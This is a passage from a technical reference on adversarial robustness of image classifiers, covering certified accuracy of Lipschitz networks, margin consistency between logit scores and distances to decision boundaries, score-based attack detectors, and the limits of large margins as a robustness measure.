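According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing currently give the best certified results for $\ell_2$ perturbations. The certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certificate for at least that radius. *LipNeXt* (2026) compares Lipschitz networks on several datasets, and these are some of the earlier results it lists:

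| Dataset | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LOT-20 | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL Large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL X-Large | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet, which at the time had the best ordinary accuracy and the best certified accuracy at 36/255 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In January 2026 LipNeXt, a design that scales to more than a billion parameters, outperformed the earlier networks on these three datasets on every measure except certified accuracy at 108/255 on CIFAR-10, where AOL's 49.0% remained the highest.

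Of the two CIFAR-10 networks in the table, the one with larger guaranteed margins has lower ordinary accuracy. AOL Large's ordinary accuracy is 5.5 percentage points lower than LOT-20's, but its certified accuracy at the largest radius is 12.7 points higher. Both networks' ordinary accuracy is well below the 89.2% of the VGG-16 network that Brooks and colleagues trained with cross-entropy alone. Even the largest radius in the table, 108/255 or about 0.42, is smaller than the usual $\ell_2$ perturbation size of 0.5.

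## How closely score and margin agree in trained networks

In principle, an input with any margin can have any positive score, and training can raise one while lowering the other. But in a particular trained network, images with high scores might usually be the ones far from a decision boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues tested this on 47 networks trained to be robust.

### Margin consistency

A network is margin-consistent if ranking inputs by score gives the same order as ranking them by margin. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, this means

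$$\gamma(x_1) \le \gamma(x_2) \iff s(x_1) \le s(x_2).$$

Ngnawé and colleagues measure both quantities for the predicted class.

They prove that a network has this property if and only if the score can perfectly separate robust from non-robust inputs. More precisely, for every perturbation size $\varepsilon$ there must be a cut-off $\lambda$ such that the inputs with scores of at most $\lambda$ are exactly those with margins of at most $\varepsilon$. The proof considers any finite set of inputs:

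1. Suppose the network is margin-consistent. Among the inputs with margins of at most $\varepsilon$, take the one with the largest margin and let $\lambda$ be its score. By consistency, the inputs with scores of at most $\lambda$ are exactly those with margins no larger than this one's, which are the non-robust inputs.
2. Suppose instead that input A has a larger margin than input B but a score no higher than B's. Set $\varepsilon$ to B's margin, so that B is non-robust and A is robust. Any cut-off that catches B also catches A, so no cut-off separates them.

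The second step omits pairs of inputs with equal margins but different scores. Such pairs violate the definition but don't prevent separation. Exact ties should hardly matter in practice.

Real networks are never perfectly consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measure their consistency with Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. To compute it, rank the inputs by score and by margin, count the pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs. Suppose three images have margins of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 and scores of 5, 1 and 20. The rankings disagree about the first two images and agree about the other two pairs, so $\tau = (2 - 1)/3 \approx 0.33$. The value ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1 + \tau)/2$.

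### Results for robustly trained networks

Most of the networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, and Ngnawé and colleagues trained a few more. They estimated the margins with the FAB attack, without limiting the perturbation size, so that the attack could reach the boundary from every image. They used all 10,000 test images for CIFAR and 1,000 images for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

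The last column of the table gives the share of robust images that a score cut-off wrongly flags as non-robust when it is high enough to catch 95% of the non-robust images.

| Networks | Perturbation size | Kendall's $\tau$ | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 networks | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
| CIFAR-10, MMA training | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.28 | 83% |
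| CIFAR-10, DyART | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.43 | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 networks | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 6% to 22% |
| ImageNet, 5 networks | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 25% to 36% |

For most of these networks, the score is a good but imperfect guide to the margin. A correlation of 0.85 means that the score and the margin put about 92% of pairs of images in the same order, and 0.68 means 84%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen non-robust image has a lower score than a randomly chosen robust one, so it would be 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. On the CIFAR datasets with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, it was between 0.93 and 0.98 for every network except the two with weak correlations.

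Those two networks were trained to enlarge the margin itself, one with MMA training and the other with DyART. In the MMA network, score and margin gave the same order for only 64% of pairs. Such training may move the boundary away from an image without raising the image's score to match. But this can't be the whole explanation, because an MMA network trained for $\ell_2$ perturbations had a correlation of 0.66.

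Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well the score ranks the images by margin, not how large their margins are, so a network with a weak correlation can still be robust. The DyART network, despite its weak correlation, had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks in the $\ell_\infty$ test, 63.9%. One CIFAR-100 network had a correlation of 0.83 but a robust accuracy of only 19.0%.

#### A learned substitute for the score

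For the two weak cases, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the margin from the features, the outputs of the classifier's last hidden layer. They used 5,000 training images with margins estimated by attack and kept 1,000 of them for validation.

| Network | Measure | Kendall's $\tau$ | AUROC | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | Score | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| MMA | Learned substitute | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
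| DyART | Score | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| DyART | Learned substitute | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

The features therefore contained information about the margin that the score did not capture. This does not conflict with the earlier argument against formulas based only on the logits, because the substitute uses the features and is fitted to one network. In most of the other networks, the substitute ranks images less accurately than the plain score does.

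### The cut-off differs from network to network

The score below which an image is flagged as vulnerable varies widely, even between networks that rank images well. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the cut-off that catches 95% of non-robust images was 1.20 in one CIFAR-10 network and 11.04 in another, so an image with a score of 5 would be flagged only in the second.

Both networks are ResNet-18s, with similar correlations of 0.82 and 0.75. Dividing every logit in the second network by 9.2 would lower its cut-off to 1.20 without changing its margins or correlation. Scale may not explain the whole difference between the cut-offs, because a few vulnerable images with unusually high scores also raise the cut-off. Even so, scores have to be calibrated separately for each network before they can be used to estimate distance.

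Calibration can require fairly few attacked images. Ngnawé and colleagues attack a random sample of test images and choose the cut-off score that best reproduces the sample's robust accuracy. They then estimate robust accuracy on the full test set as the share of images that are correctly classified and score above the cut-off. With 500 attacked images, the estimates were close to the published values except for the two weakly consistent networks. With 300, the average error was below 2 percentage points in most cases.

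### Why the rankings might agree

#### Distance in feature space

The last layer of these networks is linear, so the earlier formula for linear classifiers gives the exact distance from an image's features to the decision boundary. If the last layer's weight vectors are all equally far apart, the denominator in that formula is the same for every pair of classes, so this feature-space distance is the score divided by a constant.

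In practice the weight vectors are not quite equally spaced, so the runner-up class may not be the one with the nearest decision boundary in feature space. Ngnawé and colleagues tested the effect of this by replacing the score with the exact feature-space distance. The correlation with the margin changed by at most 0.04, and by less than that in most networks, so most of the disagreement between score and margin must come from the layers that turn images into features.

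They suggest that the rankings agree when those layers approximately preserve distances, at least in directions that lead straight to the boundary. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector of an image $x$, the condition is

$$\|x - x'\| = \kappa\,\|h(x) - h(x')\|$$

for nearby images $x'$ and some constant $\kappa$. The closest boundary point to the image then corresponds to the closest boundary point to its features, and the two distances differ only by the factor $\kappa$.

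$\kappa$ has to be about the same around every image to preserve the ranking. If the network stretches distances tenfold around one image and a hundredfold around another, a feature-space distance of 1 corresponds to a margin of 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. Ngnawé and colleagues measured the distance between the features of each image and those of its closest adversarial example, and found that it correlated with both the margin and the score. The hypothesis predicts this, but a correlation across images does not show that distances are preserved around each image.

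#### Why a Lipschitz constant is not enough

A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee margin consistency, because it only limits how high the score can be for a given margin. Suppose $\sqrt{2}L = 10$. An image with a margin of 1 can then score up to 10, and an image with a margin of 2 can score up to 20. If their scores are 8 and 3, both limits hold, but the scores rank the images in the wrong order. Even a 1-Lipschitz network, whose scores provide guaranteed margins, may therefore rank images poorly.

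#### Neural collapse

Continuing to train a network after it classifies every training image correctly may also weaken the agreement. The network then tends towards neural collapse, in which the features of all images in a class converge to the class average, the class averages become evenly spaced, and the last layer's weight vectors line up with those averages.

If the collapse were complete, every image in a class would have the same features and therefore the same score, so one could not use the score to tell a large margin from a small one. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that real networks do not collapse completely, and that the remaining differences from the class average contain the information about distance. They leave open how quickly the ranking deteriorates as a network approaches collapse.

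In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues tried to counter neural collapse in networks that identify five subtypes of lung cancer from microscope slides. They added a contrastive loss, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Because that loss can erase fine distinctions between subtypes, they also added one that compares the original features with perturbed ones.

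The reported Kendall correlations, 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, are described as the alignment between features and logits. The linear last layer computes the logits directly from the features, so these correlations do not show how well the score ranks slides by their distance from the boundary in input space.

### What the test leaves out

The margins in the main test are upper bounds found by the FAB attack. If FAB missed closer errors for some images, the true correlations could be higher or lower. The earlier comparison with AutoAttack supports the estimated share of images with margins above 8/255, but it doesn't test whether the images are ranked correctly by margin.

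The test images were also all natural. Ngnawé and colleagues did score the adversarial examples that FAB found, and 99% were below 1.64 in every network and below 0.2 in most. Each network's cut-off would have caught nearly all of its adversarial examples. But FAB searches for points just across the boundary, where the score is close to zero. An attacker could move the image farther into the wrong region to give it a higher score.

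### Ordinarily trained networks

Ordinary training produces higher scores than adversarial training, but almost no robustness at the usual perturbation sizes. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-18 networks trained both ways, with three runs for each, and measured robust accuracy with the first two attacks in AutoAttack.

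| Dataset | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.5% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 74.0% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 49.1% | 19.3% |

In the adversarially trained networks, the most common scores were near zero and few were above 5. The ordinary networks had much higher scores, but the attacks succeeded on every image, including those with the highest scores. So the networks with higher scores were less robust. Within an adversarially trained network, however, a high score is a strong sign that the image will withstand an attack.

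Ordinary and adversarially trained networks also differ in which images they score highly. Seguin and colleagues ranked the images in each class by softmax confidence. Between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, an average of 11.8% of images differed in rank by more than half the maximum possible difference. Between two adversarially trained networks, only 1.1% did. The adversarially trained networks gave their highest confidence to images of objects on plain backgrounds.

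Seguin and colleagues conclude that simple penalties on the logits are unlikely to make a network robust, because the logits of robust networks differ from those of ordinary ones in many ways besides giving lower scores.

Margin consistency is not very useful at 8/255 if no image has a margin that large, because every image is then non-robust. An ordinary network could still rank its images correctly at much smaller perturbation sizes, but Ngnawé and colleagues did not test this.

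### Using the score to detect attacks

An already altered image is a harder case than a natural image that is merely vulnerable. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* compared two ways to recognise altered images, by the softmax confidence in the predicted class and by the stability of the prediction under six mild changes, such as a small rotation, blurring or JPEG compression.

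After gradient attacks of size 2/255, the AUROC was 0.83 for stability and 0.37 for confidence. A value below 0.5 means the attacked images usually had *higher* confidence than the clean ones. But on clean images, confidence was better than stability at identifying wrong answers and took much less compute. An attacker who knows about the stability check can also evade it by searching for stable adversarial examples, although far fewer such attacks succeed.

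#### A detector based on the Lipschitz inequality

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* first bounds the score of an adversarial example. Suppose a perturbation of $\ell_2$ size $\varepsilon$ changes the class from A to B. A's logit led B's by at least the original score before the perturbation, and B's leads A's by at least the new score afterwards. The gap between the two logits has therefore changed by at least the sum of the two scores, but in a network with Lipschitz constant $L$ it can change by at most $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. The new score can't exceed $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$, so a detector that rejects every input with a score at or below that limit catches every successful attack of that size.

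The detector also rejects unaltered images with low scores. On a network with a known Lipschitz constant, trained on CIFAR-10, it caught every attack but rejected 10.5% of clean images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 58.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. These are essentially the images that the earlier inequality cannot certify at radius $\varepsilon$.

For ordinary networks, whose Lipschitz constants are unknown, the paper estimates a local constant. The detector attacks the input $z$ with perturbations of up to $\varepsilon$ to get a second point $z'$. With both scores taken for the class predicted at $z$, the estimate is

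$$L' = \frac{s(z) - s(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon},$$

and the detector refuses the input if $s(z) + s(z') \le \sqrt{2}L'\varepsilon$. Substituting the estimate into the right-hand side turns the test into $s(z) + s(z') \le s(z) - s(z')$, which simplifies to $s(z') \le 0$. The original score cancels out. The detector refuses an input exactly when its own attack removes the predicted class's lead, so it really tests whether the margin is at most $\varepsilon$.

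This explains the results on an ordinary VGG16 network for CIFAR-10. The detector caught every attack tested, because an adversarial example is always within $\varepsilon$ of an image of another class, the original. But it also rejected 29.5% of clean images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 92.7% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, because those images were themselves vulnerable. The paper's second detector also searches for a nearby point with a high score. On the same kind of network, adversarial training reduced this detector's false alarm rate at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ from 93.6% to 32.2%, while it still caught at least 99% of attacks.

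The false alarms were less frequent on larger images. On ImageNet at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the first detector rejected 34.4% of clean images and detected 99.6% of attacks with a ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, it rejected 14.0% of clean images and detected 97.0% of attacks.

The paper also counts between 62% and 82% of the attacks on VGG16 as formally certified. However, checking the condition for certification requires the original image, which a deployed detector does not have, so no one could check it when an input arrives.

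### Choosing which images to attack in training

When Asante and colleagues attacked 30% of each training batch instead of 20%, choosing images by local sensitivity still worked better than choosing them by score. At 30%, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 37.9% when images were chosen by sensitivity, 31.5% by score and 31.0% at random.

Choosing images by score did not save time either. On CIFAR-10, training took 19 minutes when attacking every image, 100 minutes when attacking the 20% chosen by score, and 16 minutes when attacking the 20% chosen by sensitivity. On CIFAR-100, choosing by sensitivity cut training time from 37 minutes to 16.

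It also achieved higher robust accuracy than attacking every image did on CIFAR-10 (38.5% versus 36.1%), CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. This is surprising, and the baseline may have been weak. The baseline's ordinary accuracy was 73.9%, while a similar network that Ngnawé and colleagues trained on attacked images reached 81.9%, with a robust accuracy of 36.9% against AutoAttack, a stronger test.

### Correct but fragile answers in foundation models

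In *FragileFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the score to language models that answer multiple-choice questions and to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They treat a correct answer as fragile if its score is below a buffer. Because raw scores vary between models and tasks, they set the buffer separately for each case, at the 25th percentile of scores on altered validation examples.

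One training method uses a matrix, with a row and a column for each option, to record which wrong options receive the probability when an answer is wrong or fragile. Penalising the matrix's spectral norm discourages the model from repeatedly shifting probability towards the same wrong options. A second penalty discourages changes in the output when the input and the model's trainable parameters change slightly.

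Li and colleagues tested three language models on two sets of questions, which they altered with typing errors, distracting text or format changes. They added their penalties to three existing training methods, and the measured fragility fell in all 18 comparisons. Accuracy on the worst-performing answer option, averaged over the three kinds of alteration, rose in 16 of them. The average gain over all 18 was about 2.7 percentage points, but many of the gains were smaller than the variation between training runs.

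The CLIP experiments used gradient attacks that changed each pixel by up to 1/255. The fragility measures fell again, but robust accuracy hardly changed. The table shows the results when the penalties were applied both in constructing the attacks and in updating the model.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Textures (DTD) | 67.6%, 67.4% | 22.7%, 22.3% |
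| Pets (OxfordPets) | 89.5%, 89.8% | 20.3%, 20.8% |
| Objects (Caltech101) | 95.0%, 94.9% | 64.6%, 64.8% |

Reducing a score-based fragility measure therefore did little to protect CLIP against worst-case changes to the image. The language experiments do not show whether reducing the measure enlarged margins in language models, because they tested only a few fixed kinds of edit and did not search for the smallest change that alters the answer.

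## What a large margin does and does not show

The margin is an incomplete measure of robustness. It gives the distance to the nearest error in one norm, but an application may also depend on how common errors are beyond that distance, or on changes that are large in that norm. A margin can also be so large that the classifier keeps its answer when the correct answer has changed.

### The worst direction and a random one

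An input with 3,072 coordinates, like a CIFAR-10 image, might lie 0.5 from a flat decision boundary, with every point on the far side misclassified. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate would have a typical length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.54$, about 11 times the margin.

Yet the noise almost never changes the class, because it would have to move the input by 0.5 in the one direction perpendicular to the boundary. The noise in any single direction has a standard deviation of 0.1, so 0.5 is five standard deviations. The probability of crossing the boundary is $\Phi(-5)$, or about 3 in 10 million.

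Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same formula in reverse. If noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ around an input causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, a flat boundary must be at a distance of $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from that input. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$ puts the boundary only 0.23 away. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks by finding the noise level that caused 1% errors around each test image, then using a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

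A network can therefore handle random noise well and still have tiny margins. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks under attacks and under random noise. The table below shows three of its ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10. The noise added to each pixel value is uniform, up to the stated size. The last two columns count only images that the network classified correctly without noise.

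| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct with noise of 0.03 | Correct with noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to noise "for free", and they suggest there may be little practical need for methods that target noise alone. But the noise columns leave out the images that each network misclassifies even without noise. If we count those as errors, the adversarially trained network does worse than the ordinary one under mild random noise, despite its larger margins. With noise of 0.03, it is right on 83.5% of images and the ordinary network on 92.6%. It does better only when the noise is stronger, with 79.5% against 44.6% at 0.12.

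Requiring a classifier to be right on an entire ball is much stricter than requiring it to be right on nearly all of it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calculates that if errors may fill a share $\rho$ of a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, a flat boundary must be about $\varepsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)/\sqrt{d}$ from the ball's center. With 3,072 dimensions and $\rho$ = 1%, that distance is $0.042\varepsilon$, while $\rho = 0$ requires the full $\varepsilon$. In the theoretical model studied there, the accuracy lost to the looser requirement, with $\rho$ fixed, shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$, but the accuracy lost to the stricter one does not shrink. Which requirement is appropriate depends on whether anyone is searching for errors, since an attacker needs to find only one.

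#### Same radius, different risk

For a two-class linear classifier, the margin fully determines how often Gaussian noise causes an error, but this is not true of classifiers in general. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) describes two inputs that both have errors within the same radius. For the first input, 99% of the points within that radius keep the correct class, compared with only 1% for the second. Both inputs fail a test that allows no errors within the radius, even though a random change is far more likely to cause an error for the second.

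Two inputs with the same margin can differ in how often random noise changes their class. Suppose one input has a single flat boundary at a distance of 0.5, and another has nine at the same distance, one for each rival class and all perpendicular to each other. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, the first input has a 2.3% chance of changing class. The second keeps its class only if the noise crosses none of the nine boundaries, so its chance of changing class is $1 - 0.977^9$, or about 19%.

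In real networks the boundaries are usually not perpendicular, so multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer. Han and colleagues instead use a multivariate normal distribution that accounts for the angles between the boundaries. They estimate the distance to each boundary from the logit gap and its gradient, as in the first-order estimate of the margin. This takes much less computation than sampling, which needed about 10,000 noisy copies per image to give a stable estimate. Like the first-order estimate, though, it is less reliable where the network is strongly curved.

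### Margins in different directions

One can also measure a separate margin for each set of directions, as the distance to the nearest error within that set. With a flat boundary, the distance within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions is typically about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the full margin. In the example above, someone who could change the image only along 100 random directions would have to move it by about 2.8 instead of 0.5.

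In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) show that a network's margins are small in the directions that help it tell the classes apart. They trained a network with ten hidden layers on synthetic 100-dimensional data in which a single direction determined the class and the rest contained only noise. The median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction, 27.9 within a three-dimensional subspace chosen without regard to that direction, and 102 within a random three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it.

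For photographs, nobody knows the informative directions in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues split images into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies contain broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies contain fine detail. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. Swapping the low and high frequencies in the training images largely swapped the margins too, so the pattern comes from the data and not just from the network's architecture.

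On CIFAR-10 the margins were more even across frequencies. Removing the high frequencies from the training images made the network almost insensitive to them, and its accuracy on unfiltered test images fell by only about 3 percentage points. But a network trained on unfiltered images classified just 27% of the filtered ones correctly. Filtering is a large change by any norm, and here it changed the images in directions that this network relied on.

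These margins come from a version of DeepFool, so they are upper bounds. The differences are large enough that this probably doesn't affect the overall pattern.

Measuring the distance to the decision boundary in many directions can also help detect attacks. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) describes adversarial examples that keep their wrong class under small perturbations, which defeats a defence that checks only a small ball around the input. The distances in many directions still differed between these examples and ordinary images, although the experiments covered only a few kinds of attack.

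### Margins that are too large

A classifier should keep its answer only as long as the answer is right. If a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, a network that still answers "3" has made a mistake, but this counts as robustness under the definition of the margin.

#### The ceiling set by the data

As noted earlier, the margins in a dataset cannot all be larger than half the smallest distance between inputs of different classes. *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, 2022) proposes a different limit, the smallest distance from any image to any weighted average of its nearest neighbours from another class. The distances below are in $\ell_2$.

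| Dataset | Half the smallest distance between classes | Smallest distance to a blend |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.38 | 0.58 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| MNIST | 1.20 | 1.65 |

The new limit is lower only for SVHN and CIFAR-10, although the paper's abstract states that it is lower for common benchmarks in general. The SVHN figures are also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 1.00 and 0.53. The smallest distances between classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 (2.40 and 2.75) are shorter than the 3.03 and 3.61 that Risse and colleagues found, so the limits calculated from their figures earlier in this reference may be too high.

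The blends are a weaker constraint than real images of another class. Most of the CIFAR-10 blends that Kienitz and colleagues inspected were blurs with no recognisable object, so they have no correct class. When they added blends to the training set with the original image's label, test accuracy fell. The effect on robustness was mixed. Accuracy rose from 52% to 60% under Gaussian noise and from 32% to 42% under Gaussian blur, but fell from 69% to 65% under defocus blur.

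The customary $\ell_2$ perturbation size of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 is just below the limit that Kienitz and colleagues give. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74, three times that limit. They calculate that changing 340 of the 1,024 pixels by 8/255 is enough to exceed it, but a perturbation of that length need not move the image towards a blend. The limit for CIFAR-10 is about 0.135, or 34/255, based on the $\ell_\infty$ distances that Risse and colleagues measured.

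#### Changing the digit without changing the answer

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues show that real networks can be too robust. They looked for invariance-based adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that what they show changes but the network's answer does not. An automated method changed MNIST digits to resemble the nearest image of another digit, and one of the researchers edited others by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

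| $\ell_\infty$ size | Automated changes | Changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

For one network, at least 87% of test images provably had $\ell_\infty$ margins of 0.4 or more. On 100 images altered automatically by changes of that size, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time and the human labels only 63% of the time. On 50 images edited by hand, its answers matched the human labels 12% of the time. Although the certificates were mathematically correct, the certified answer was wrong for many of these images.

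The distance between images in a dataset can overstate the useful margin. Based on the closest MNIST pair, every image could have an $\ell_\infty$ margin of up to 0.44, and Risse and colleagues considered 0.3 a reasonable goal. Yet people saw a different digit in about a quarter of the hand-edited images at 0.3. MNIST contains few odd digits that lie between classes, so a network can ignore them without losing test accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels brighter than one half. In MNIST this count helps to identify an 8, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Changes of 0.4 barely affect the count because most pixels are close to black or white.

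In their experiments, networks trained against larger perturbations agreed with people less often on these examples. This happened even when the training perturbations were smaller than 0.1. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), uses a linear map to explain why resistance to small changes does not prevent this kind of error. A map can have both a small largest singular value, which limits how much a small change can affect the output, and a large null space, which contains the changes that have no effect.

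#### Can a better radius solve the problem?

A smaller radius avoids some of these errors but leaves others. Suppose the nearest image with a different true class is at distance $r$, and some images farther away than $r$ still show the original object. A network with a margin above $r$ misclassifies that nearest image, while one with a margin below $r$ may misclassify the more distant images of the original object. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without this conflict is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because a nearest-neighbour classifier using that distance would always be right.

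Several papers instead adapt the margin to each image. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) attributes the accuracy lost in adversarial training to overestimated margins, since the usual method assumes that an image keeps its label however large the perturbation. It gradually raises the margin allowed for each training example and treats falling validation accuracy as a sign that the margins are too large. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly argues that adversarial training pushes the boundary farther than necessary in the attacked directions, into regions occupied by natural images of other classes. Both explanations are plausible, but accuracy could also drop because the network is too small or has too little data.

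Tramèr and colleagues combined adversarial training with small rotations and shifts of the training images. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

The problem is less severe at the perturbation sizes researchers usually test on photographs, but it does not disappear. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, then a record, and predicted from the trend that larger networks and datasets would level off at about 90%. From a small study of the attacked images that fooled its best network, the paper estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks produce images that no longer fit their labels. A network would then have to classify those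 images incorrectly to reach 100% robust accuracy.

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, replace the norm with a measure that depends on direction. For an image $x$, a direction $u$ of length 1 is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true class. If that happens at distance $g(x, u)$, the threat of a perturbation $\delta$ is

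$$\max_{u} \frac{\max(\delta \cdot u,\, 0)}{g(x, u)},$$

with the maximum taken over all unsafe directions. Suppose there is one unsafe direction and the class changes at a distance of 2. A perturbation of length 1 along it has a threat of 0.5, while one of length 3 perpendicular to it has a threat of 0. In practice, the unsafe directions lead from the image to training images of other classes. On ImageNet, blur, noise and compression got low values even when their norms were large. The measure still depends on which training images are available, so it can miss an unsafe direction that none of them represents.

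### Changes that no small ball contains

Many ordinary changes to an image are large in an $\ell_p$ norm. Shifting a white vertical line, 20 pixels high and one pixel wide, to the right by one pixel changes 40 pixels completely, which is an $\ell_2$ distance of 6.3. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves it by 5.5. A certificate for a radius of 0.5 covers neither change.

Training for larger margins might still help indirectly, but the evidence is mixed. *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (2024) notes that some studies find a positive link between adversarial training and robustness to common corruptions, while others find the two independent. Ford and colleagues' results, from a benchmark with 15 types of corruption including noise, blur and weather, suggest that the type matters. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved the overall result and helped most with blur.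 But under the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 86% for an ordinary one, and it also did much worse in severe fog.

*RAMP* (2024) tested CIFAR-10 networks on common corruptions and on attacks of types not used in their training. A network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks averaged 73% on the common corruptions, and one designed for natural corruptions averaged 91%. The $\ell_\infty$ network did better than the other under attacks that distort the image elastically (57% versus 13%), but worse under fog attacks (45% versus 75%).

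Training with a modest perturbation radius may work best against everyday corruptions. In *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023), a form of adversarial training with perturbations of only 2/255 had the highest average accuracy across 15 corruptions, 3.7 percentage points ahead of the next method, and kept an ordinary accuracy of 94%. All these experiments compare training methods without isolating the margin, so other effects of training could explain some of the differences.

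Text adds a further difficulty because its inputs are discrete. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) distinguishes the largest safe distance from the distance to the nearest failure, which can differ when there are gaps between possible inputs. If every edit of one or two words is safe and every edit of three words fails, the largest safe distance is 2 and the distance to the nearest failure is 3. The number of words changed is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Inserting "not" can reverse the correct answer, while a complete rewording may leave it unchanged.

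### What margins on training data imply about new data

Sokolić and colleagues introduced their definition of the margin to help bound the generalisation error, the difference between the error rate on the training set and the expected error rate on new inputs from the same source. Their bound uses the covering number $\mathcal{N}(\rho)$, the smallest number of balls of radius $\rho$ needed to cover the input space.

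Suppose every training input has a margin above $\gamma$. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Cover the input space with balls of radius $\gamma/2$, and divide each ball by true class. With $C$ classes this gives at most $C\,\mathcal{N}(\gamma/2)$ cells.
2. Any two inputs in the same cell have the same true class and are at most $\gamma$ apart.
3. If a cell contains a training input, the classifier is therefore right about every input in that cell.
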